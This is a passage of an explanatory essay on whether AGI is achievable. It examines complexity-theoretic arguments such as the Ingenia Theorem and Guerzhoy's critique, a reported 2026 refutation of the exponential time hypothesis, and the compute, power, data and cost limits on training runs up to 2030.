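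Even if all this is right, it limits only consciousness. Lerchner says voltages alone determine what a chip does, so the machine would behave the same way whether or not its symbols meant anything. He describes AGI as "a powerful, but inherently non-sentient tool", which assumes that a machine could have general intelligence without experiencing anything.

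## Whether learning or search is too slow in theory (from 2023)

Landgrebe and Smith believe that nobody can find a generally intelligent program, but they have no mathematical proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024, preprint 2023), Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a team of cognitive and computer scientists, say they have one. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human abilities could exist, but they argue that learning such a program from examples of human behaviour is intractable, whatever method the learner uses.

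### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of situations and what people did in them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Each situation s is a string of n bits. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, a smaller set Bₛ contains those that a person might show in that situation. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, at most K bits long, for which

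Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the chance that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the score it would get by choosing behaviours at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n².

This is a very low standard. Suppose there are ten possible behaviours and two of them are human-like, so random choice scores 20%. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², a score of 20.01% is enough. The learning method also only has to succeed with some similarly small probability.

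Van Rooij and colleagues also allow the program to run quickly once found. Their claim is only about how long finding it takes.

### The proof

The proof uses the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which has no special connection to people. The input is a set of example n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of at most k bits always gives the right label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than flipping a coin, and the task is to work out which. Hirahara (2022) proved that this is NP-hard in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

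Anyone with a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the learning method with K set to k.
2. Test the resulting program on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program that scores best.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin flip, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

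If a perfect program exists, the learning method will sometimes find a program that beats chance, and repeating the method enough times makes finding one almost certain. If no good program exists, the method can't find one that beats chance. Repeating the method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in tractable time, with a very small probability of error. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, and if they are right, there is no fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem.

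Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and call such systems "decoys". They say that if a system seems human-like, its testers haven't been critical enough. Building language, reasoning and perception separately and then joining them wouldn't help, because that would also be a tractable method for the whole problem.

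### Whether human behaviour can be treated as arbitrary

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, places the flaw in the first step of the procedure. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the examples as a record of what people do, but their proof runs the learning method on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which could follow almost any pattern. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on those examples, so its existence would not lead to a contradiction.

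The proof does work if Dr. Ingenia's method has to succeed on arbitrary data. But then it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, and programs have still learned others.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A person's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Photographs also have regular structure at every scale. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace human-like AI in the proof with labelling photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that this labelling is intractable to learn, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

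Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that people are so versatile that their behaviour is close to arbitrary. They describe human-level intelligence as the ability to solve arbitrary new problems, and note that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. If people can carry out any algorithm, some of their behaviour should be as hard to learn as anything in Perfect-vs-Chance.

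Guerzhoy considers such a repair and doubts that it would work. People have limited working memory, so they usually write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation. If those steps are in the data, learning may become much easier, as it did for the transformers that learned the ball-and-cup puzzle from written steps. Without those steps, the task may be impossible but also uninteresting. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, and failing at this would not make a machine less intelligent than a person.

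Another problem with the repair is that someone following an unfamiliar procedure normally has instructions for it, and those instructions are part of the situation. A machine that can follow instructions could match the person without working out the procedure from examples of its results.

Guerzhoy adds that every real learning method has an inductive bias, meaning it finds some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks suit images because their structure matches regularities in images. A proof that AGI is unlearnable would have to show that no method's bias suits human behaviour. He accepts that people may never find such a method, and says he has not proved that AGI is learnable.

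He is right about the disputed step. Existing language models are also some evidence that human behaviour is much easier to learn than the patterns in Perfect-vs-Chance. The scaling law described earlier implies that a model with 70 billion weights typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, while a random choice from 50,000 tokens would be right 0.002% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex, but models can now process whole books, and they usually predict text better when they have more of the preceding text.

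### The limit on the program's size

Hirahara's hard cases also depend on a limit that AI developers don't face. In these cases, a string's label is 1 if certain positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the string 100 has label 1, 010 has label 0 and 001 has label 1. Then only the first and third positions count, so 111 has label 0.

Such rules are easy to learn. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations, finds one that fits the data. For strings of 1,000 bits, this takes about a billion steps, or roughly a second on an ordinary computer. But it is difficult to determine whether a much shorter program could do the same job.

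Writing down which positions count takes one bit per position, or n bits in all, so a learner that may use slightly more than n bits can solve all of these cases. They are hard only if the program has to be shorter than about n bits, which is the length of the description of a single situation.

Language models, by contrast, are much larger than the situations they respond to. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights contains 560 billion bits, while a text of a million characters takes up about eight million bits, so the model is about 70,000 times as large as the text.

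Removing the size limit wouldn't make every pattern learnable. Hirahara explains that if standard assumptions in cryptography are true, no fast method can learn certain functions with a program of any practical size. Van Rooij and colleagues could base a similar theorem on those functions. But these functions are essentially codes designed to hide their pattern, and people can't learn them from examples either.

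### Worst cases and typical cases

Even if learning human behaviour were NP-hard in general, the cases that matter might still be easy. NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, which can be a misleading guide to other cases, as it is for the satisfiability problem (SAT). SAT is the same as 3-SAT, except that a condition, such as "A is true or B is false", can involve any number of variables.

Suppose a problem has 1,000 true-or-false variables. The first must be true, and if any variable is true, the next must be true too. Brute-force search could try up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings. A program called a SAT solver sets the first variable to true, which forces the second to be true, and continues down the list, finishing after about 1,000 steps.

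Real problems are more complicated, but they often contain long chains of this kind. When a modern solver reaches a contradiction, it finds which earlier choices caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. Engineers use solvers to check chip designs and software, and some of these problems have millions of variables.

Solvers still fail on some small problems, such as proving that 21 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 20 holes. A person sees this immediately by counting. A standard solver that receives the puzzle as a plain list of conditions can't use counting, and the time it needs grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A program that can count solves the puzzle at once, so the right inductive bias makes a great difference here too.

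According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbroken. Nobody has ruled out the possibility that P differs from NP and yet every NP problem is easy on average. Hirahara observes that a modest improvement to his theorem would rule this out, but the theorem currently covers only the worst case.

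A proof that AGI is out of reach would therefore have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy (2026) says in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that neither cognitive science nor the theory of computation is developed enough to support such a proof.

### Why the same bound would apply to brains

A limit on every possible learning method would also limit people. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thinking is a computation, so a child's brain is running a learning method. Children learn to behave as people do within about 20 years, from much less text than a language model is trained on.

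Children surely don't learn everything from examples, because their genes give them a head start, but evolution had to find those genes, and it is a physical process too. Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process can tractably produce human-level language, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, perhaps on one planet among a vast number. He would sooner doubt that P differs from NP than believe in such a coincidence.

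A simpler explanation is that producing intelligence isn't an NP-hard problem of this kind. Evolution could succeed with any animal that coped well, whereas Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce a set of behaviours chosen in advance. AGI developers have similar freedom to evolution, because a machine only has to match people's abilities, not their behaviour. Repeating evolution's search was estimated to take 10⁴¹ FLOP, so its example doesn't show that the search takes little computation. But developers have billions of pages of human writing to learn from, which evolution did not.

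### The exponential time hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It is a more precise claim about 3-SAT than NP-hardness. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

Brute-force search takes about 2ⁿ steps, so its c is 1. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, so its c is about 0.69. For 100 variables, at a billion steps a second, this reduces the time from 40 trillion years to about 25,000 years. ETH allowed better algorithms to lower c further, but not below some positive value.

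A stronger version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which each condition involves up to k variables. It states that the best possible value of c approaches 1 as k increases, so brute force would be nearly the best method when the conditions are long.

Both hypotheses are false. On 16 October 2026, an unreleased version of Claude found an algorithm that runs in less than 2^(cn) time for every positive c once n is large enough. Anthropic reports that this took 14 million tokens of output and no human input. On 26 October, before Anthropic had published, OpenAI announced a similar algorithm from one of its own models. Both algorithms also count how many settings of the variables meet all the conditions, which the original problem does not require. Lean, the proof-checking language used for the Riemann hypothesis, has verified both results.

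For any fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT in

2^O(n log log n/√log n)

steps, apart from a factor that grows only as a fixed power of the input's size. (The bound checked in Lean is slightly weaker. Szeider examined that formal statement and found that it expresses the intended result correctly.) The O means that the formula leaves out a constant. The number that multiplies n in the exponent, log log n/√log n, plays the role of c, and it falls towards zero as n grows. But it falls extremely slowly, as one can see by taking logarithms to base 2 and setting the constant to 1.

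| Number of variables, n | Value that replaces c |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1 |
| 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) | 0.5 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) | 0.31 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ (nearly 20,000 digits) | 0.06 |

By this estimate, the formula doesn't improve on the 1985 algorithm until there are more than 2⁶⁴ variables. The actual algorithm is even less practical. Szeider used the choices and tests in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a problem must be before the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version in the main text needs 2 to the power of ten billion variables. The threshold mentioned earlier, 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions), is for a version in an appendix that achieves the bound above. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81.

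Szeider's calculation covers only OpenAI's algorithm, and other versions may start to help sooner. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali have already published simpler proofs, though they aimed for clarity rather than speed.

### What the disproof changes

Researchers had used ETH and SETH to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives some examples. If ETH were true, finding a group of k mutual friends among n people could not be much faster than checking every group of k. If SETH were true, finding two perpendicular vectors in a long list could not be much faster than comparing every pair. These conclusions may still be true, but the main argument for them no longer holds.

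P versus NP remains open. ETH implies that P and NP differ, so its disproof removes one possible way to prove that they differ, but it doesn't show that they are equal. They are equal only if some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and the new algorithm's running time still grows faster than that.

The result also doesn't speed up every NP problem. Programs can translate other NP problems into 3-SAT, but the translation often adds many variables. Suppose the problem of planning a tour of 100 cities becomes a formula with 10,000 variables. Even if c were 0.1, solving the formula would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, while the best direct method takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰. Computational Complexity reports that the new algorithm gives no improvement for planning tours, or for choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target.

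The Ingenia Theorem still holds too, because Hirahara's result doesn't depend on ETH. The theorem would have been more vulnerable to the disproof if it had relied on an earlier result by Rahul Ilango, who showed that finding the smallest circuit that fits incomplete data is hard if ETH is true. In the same 2022 paper, Hirahara showed that this problem is NP-hard without assuming ETH.

The disproof of ETH does weaken one interpretation of the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues say that learning human behaviour would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data. But even if P and NP differ, an NP-hard problem may need far fewer than 2ⁿ steps. ETH was a common reason to expect truly exponential growth, so anyone who still expects it for a learning problem now needs a different argument.

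## Limits on the size of a training run (from 2024)

Nobody has proved that learning a generally intelligent program must take too long, but developers can train only with the computing power they can assemble and coordinate. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculated the point at which adding chips stops helping because the chips spend too long exchanging data. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated how large training runs could grow given limits on electricity, chip production, training data and latency, but nobody knows how large a run AGI would need.

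### How developers split a training run

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, a second calculation runs backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change, and the software changes the weights. The next step needs the new weights, so it has to wait. Within a step, each layer also has to wait for the layer before it. Developers can divide the rest of the work among chips in four ways:

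- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups have to combine their proposed changes after every step.
- Tensor parallelism divides the weights of each layer among chips, which have to add up their partial results at every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, like an assembly line. To keep all the chips busy, the batch has to go through in many small pieces.
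- Expert parallelism suits models that use only some of their weights for each token. It puts the separate groups of weights, called experts, on different chips.

Large runs combine these methods because dividing the work in several ways takes less communication than dividing it ever more finely in one way.

### When moving data takes longer than arithmetic

As chips are added, each one does a smaller share of the work, but its arithmetic shrinks faster than the data it has to exchange. If a chip's block of weights shrinks from 20,000 by 20,000 to 10,000 by 10,000, its arithmetic falls to a quarter, while the results it has to exchange fall only by half. With enough chips, each one spends more time exchanging data than calculating.

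Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated this point for servers with eight H100 chips each. Suppose a server holds blocks of d × d weights and processes m tokens at a time. It does 6d²m multiplications (each with an addition) and receives 8dm numbers from other servers. If it can do C multiplications and receive B numbers a second, the two take equally long when

6d²m/C = 8dm/B, so d = 4C/3B

C is about 4 × 10¹⁵ and B is about 2 × 10¹¹, so the block must be at least about 26,000 on a side. The memory wall likewise requires m to be at least about 590 tokens.

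These minimums determine how many servers a run can keep busy. Let N be the number of weights, b the number of tokens in a batch and L the number of layers. One step contains Nb/(d²m) pieces of the minimum size. Each server must process 4L of these pieces one after another, because it holds two blocks of weights and the batch must be split into about 2L parts to keep the pipeline full. The run can therefore use Nb/(4Ld²m) servers.

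By the usual rule of 20 training tokens per weight, training takes 60N² multiplications. Setting this equal to what the servers can do in a time t gives

N = bCt/(240Ld²m)

For a batch of four million tokens, 100 layers and a three-month run, N is about 12 trillion. Since a multiplication and an addition count as two FLOP, the run takes 120N², or about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and uses roughly 2.4 million H100s. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph got the same figure from a more detailed simulation.

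A larger run is still possible, but less efficient. In a typical case, eight times as many chips would each work at half the speed, so the whole cluster would be only four times as fast.

### When delay stops a run altogether

Even with unlimited chips, training steps must run one after another, and so must the layers within each step. Multiplying two blocks of numbers on a chip takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, however small the blocks are, and sharing the result takes about as long again. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore allowed 9 microseconds for each multiplication, including sharing its result. Their simplified model has two multiplications per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step through 100 layers takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

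A three-month run can fit about 2.2 billion of these steps. With four million tokens per step, the model can train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 430 trillion weights. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding more chips could not make a three-month run larger.

Both limits are proportional to the square of b/L, the batch size divided by the number of layers, so doubling that ratio would allow a run four times as large. Both are also proportional to the square of the training time, so a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month run. Better equipment would raise the limits too.

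| Assumption | Run size at which efficiency starts to fall (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s with standard links | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 10²⁹ |
| The fast links inside a server extended to every chip | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Standard equipment, but batches that grow faster with the size of the run | 3 × 10³³ |

Batch size affects the limit most and is the least certain factor. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights, but beyond some size the extra accuracy hardly helps. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that the useful batch size grows roughly as the cube root of a run's total computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed the sixth root, and they consider the DeepSeek figure rather optimistic for the largest runs. Their own model is optimistic in assuming that chips never fail.

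The data-movement limit is a bottleneck, since better links or a different shape of model would raise it. The speed of light sets a hard limit on how short delays can be, but light crosses 300 metres in one microsecond, so most of the 9 microseconds comes from present chips and networks. The delay limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP is therefore a bottleneck too. A run that large is also far beyond anyone's budget, since even 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

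### Four constraints up to 2030

Epoch AI combined delay with three constraints on supply.

| Constraint | Largest run it allows by 2030 (FLOP) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | bottleneck |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | bottleneck |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | bottleneck |
| Delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | bottleneck, with a hard limit well above it |

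Taking them together, it concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would most likely be the first constraint to limit growth. That is 400 times the size of Grok 4's training run, still the largest with a public estimate in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they will pass 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where data movement starts to reduce H100 utilization, in late 2027 and reach 2 × 10²⁹ in about spring 2029.

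About a third of that growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs. Developers are unlikely to let a run last more than a year, because better chips and methods would make it out of date. Epoch AI warns that if runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

### Power

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s in 2024, which required about 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. The larger run would then need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts.

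The forecast was for single sites to reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, is already in that range at about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, going from 1.1 to 6 gigawatts would take about two years, so power is growing fast enough for the forecast so far.

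Developers can also spread a run over several sites, because copies of the model only have to combine their changes once per step. Combining them over an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre would add 110 milliseconds of signal delay per step. A 300-day run would have time for 240 million steps, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP if each batch had 60 million tokens. The links would also need enough capacity to carry the changes, but Epoch AI considered that cheaper to arrange than the electricity.

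Building power stations for the chips would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030. Gas and solar plants can take under two years to build, but new transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten, so waiting for them could delay a training run by years.

### Chips and memory

Epoch AI estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. In 2024 the factories that etch the processors had spare capacity. The shortages were in advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and in high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use. Memory makers had sold nearly all their production until 2026.

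Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30% to 100% a year and new chips to be 44% faster each year, which would increase the computing power produced 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Actual growth has been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which is in the upper half of the expected range. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although this refers to whole chips and doesn't cover memory separately.

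The largest sites are growing faster than total production. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months. In May 2026 the largest site had the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, and one company plans a site equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028. The May 2026 site could do about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic in three months at 40% of peak speed, four times the total used to train Grok 4.

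AI developers could also get more chips by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Taking a larger share would be a one-off gain, and developers need the same chips both to train models and to run them for customers.

### Training data

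By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text after duplicates are removed. Images and video might add the equivalent of another 400 trillion, but it is unclear how much they would improve a model's reasoning.

Much of the web's text is also of poor quality. If developers discarded 80% of it and trained on the rest once, they would have 100 trillion tokens, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only six times the size of Grok 4's. Training on the same text ten times could allow a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP if repeated text worked as well as new text, which is optimistic. The shortage of good text may therefore limit training runs well before 2030.

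Models can generate more training data. This works best where a program can check the results, as in mathematics and software, because developers can keep only the correct answers. Epoch AI guessed that generating a full set of training data this way might double the computing a run needs. But it noted that nobody had yet shown this to work for the main stage of training a leading model, and that training on too much generated text can make models worse. Data is still a bottleneck, though no mathematical result sets how much a general learner needs.

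### Money

The computers for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas New Carlisle cost about $35 billion. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. The companies would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding at that rate. In August, a study of Anthropic's plans nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

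Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 update, judged that growth could continue to 2030. It listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated the effect of such a slowdown. They measure progress in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware, so an algorithm that needs a third as much computing for the same result triples effective compute. Each year the computing a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10.

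If investment stayed level, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, so a thousandfold increase would take about 4.6 years instead of three. Genewein and colleagues use a slightly lower rate, at least fourfold a year, for the fall in the cost of running a given AI task. A halt to investment growth would therefore delay AGI rather than prevent it, provided the other two trends continued.

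### Whether better algorithms can replace chips

That proviso is disputed, because better algorithms may themselves depend on having more chips. OpenAI's GPT-5 is evidence that algorithms can substitute for computing. It outperformed GPT-4.5 although OpenAI used less computing to train it, mainly by putting more work into the later stages of training on a smaller model. Grok 4 is further evidence. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, its developer used more data in the first stage of training than anyone had before, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

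Developers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and running finished models. It also thinks OpenAI took GPT-5's approach about as far as it could at the time, because going further would have required data OpenAI didn't have, or more experiments than it had the computing power or time to run. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

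Better algorithms can make up for some shortage of chips, as they have for a decade. But the threefold yearly gain comes from a period when the computing power used for experiments was also growing fast. If that growth stopped, algorithms would probably improve more slowly, and 4.5-fold a year would be too optimistic.

### When software gets ahead of hardware

AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI, so software might advance faster than companies can build data centres. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this by comparing how much each improvement in AI speeds up further research with how much harder further progress becomes. If the speedup is larger, improvements amplify one another.

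Burtsev then added a physical limit: nobody can deploy a system until there is enough computing power to run it. In the example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the available computing power grows by about 28% a year. Without the limit, software would reach AGI after 13 years and superintelligence after 25. With it, the delays depend on how the available computing power compares with what AGI needs when the software is ready. The following figures apply Burtsev's formulas to the three cases in the paper.

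| Computing available, as a multiple of what AGI needs | Delay to AGI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none |
| 2 | none | about 4 years |
| 0.75 | about 1 year | about 8 years |

All these inputs are illustrative, and the growth rate of 28% a year is low by current standards. Capacity takes 18 years to grow a hundredfold at that rate, but would take about five years at the recent growth rate of chip sales, 2.5-fold a year.

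In the basic model, a shortage of computing power delays deployment but doesn't change whether improvements amplify one another. Burtsev notes that this could stop being true if more computing power also made research more productive or shortened the time between one system and the next. AI research depends heavily on experiments, which need chips, so a shortage of chips would probably slow software progress as well.
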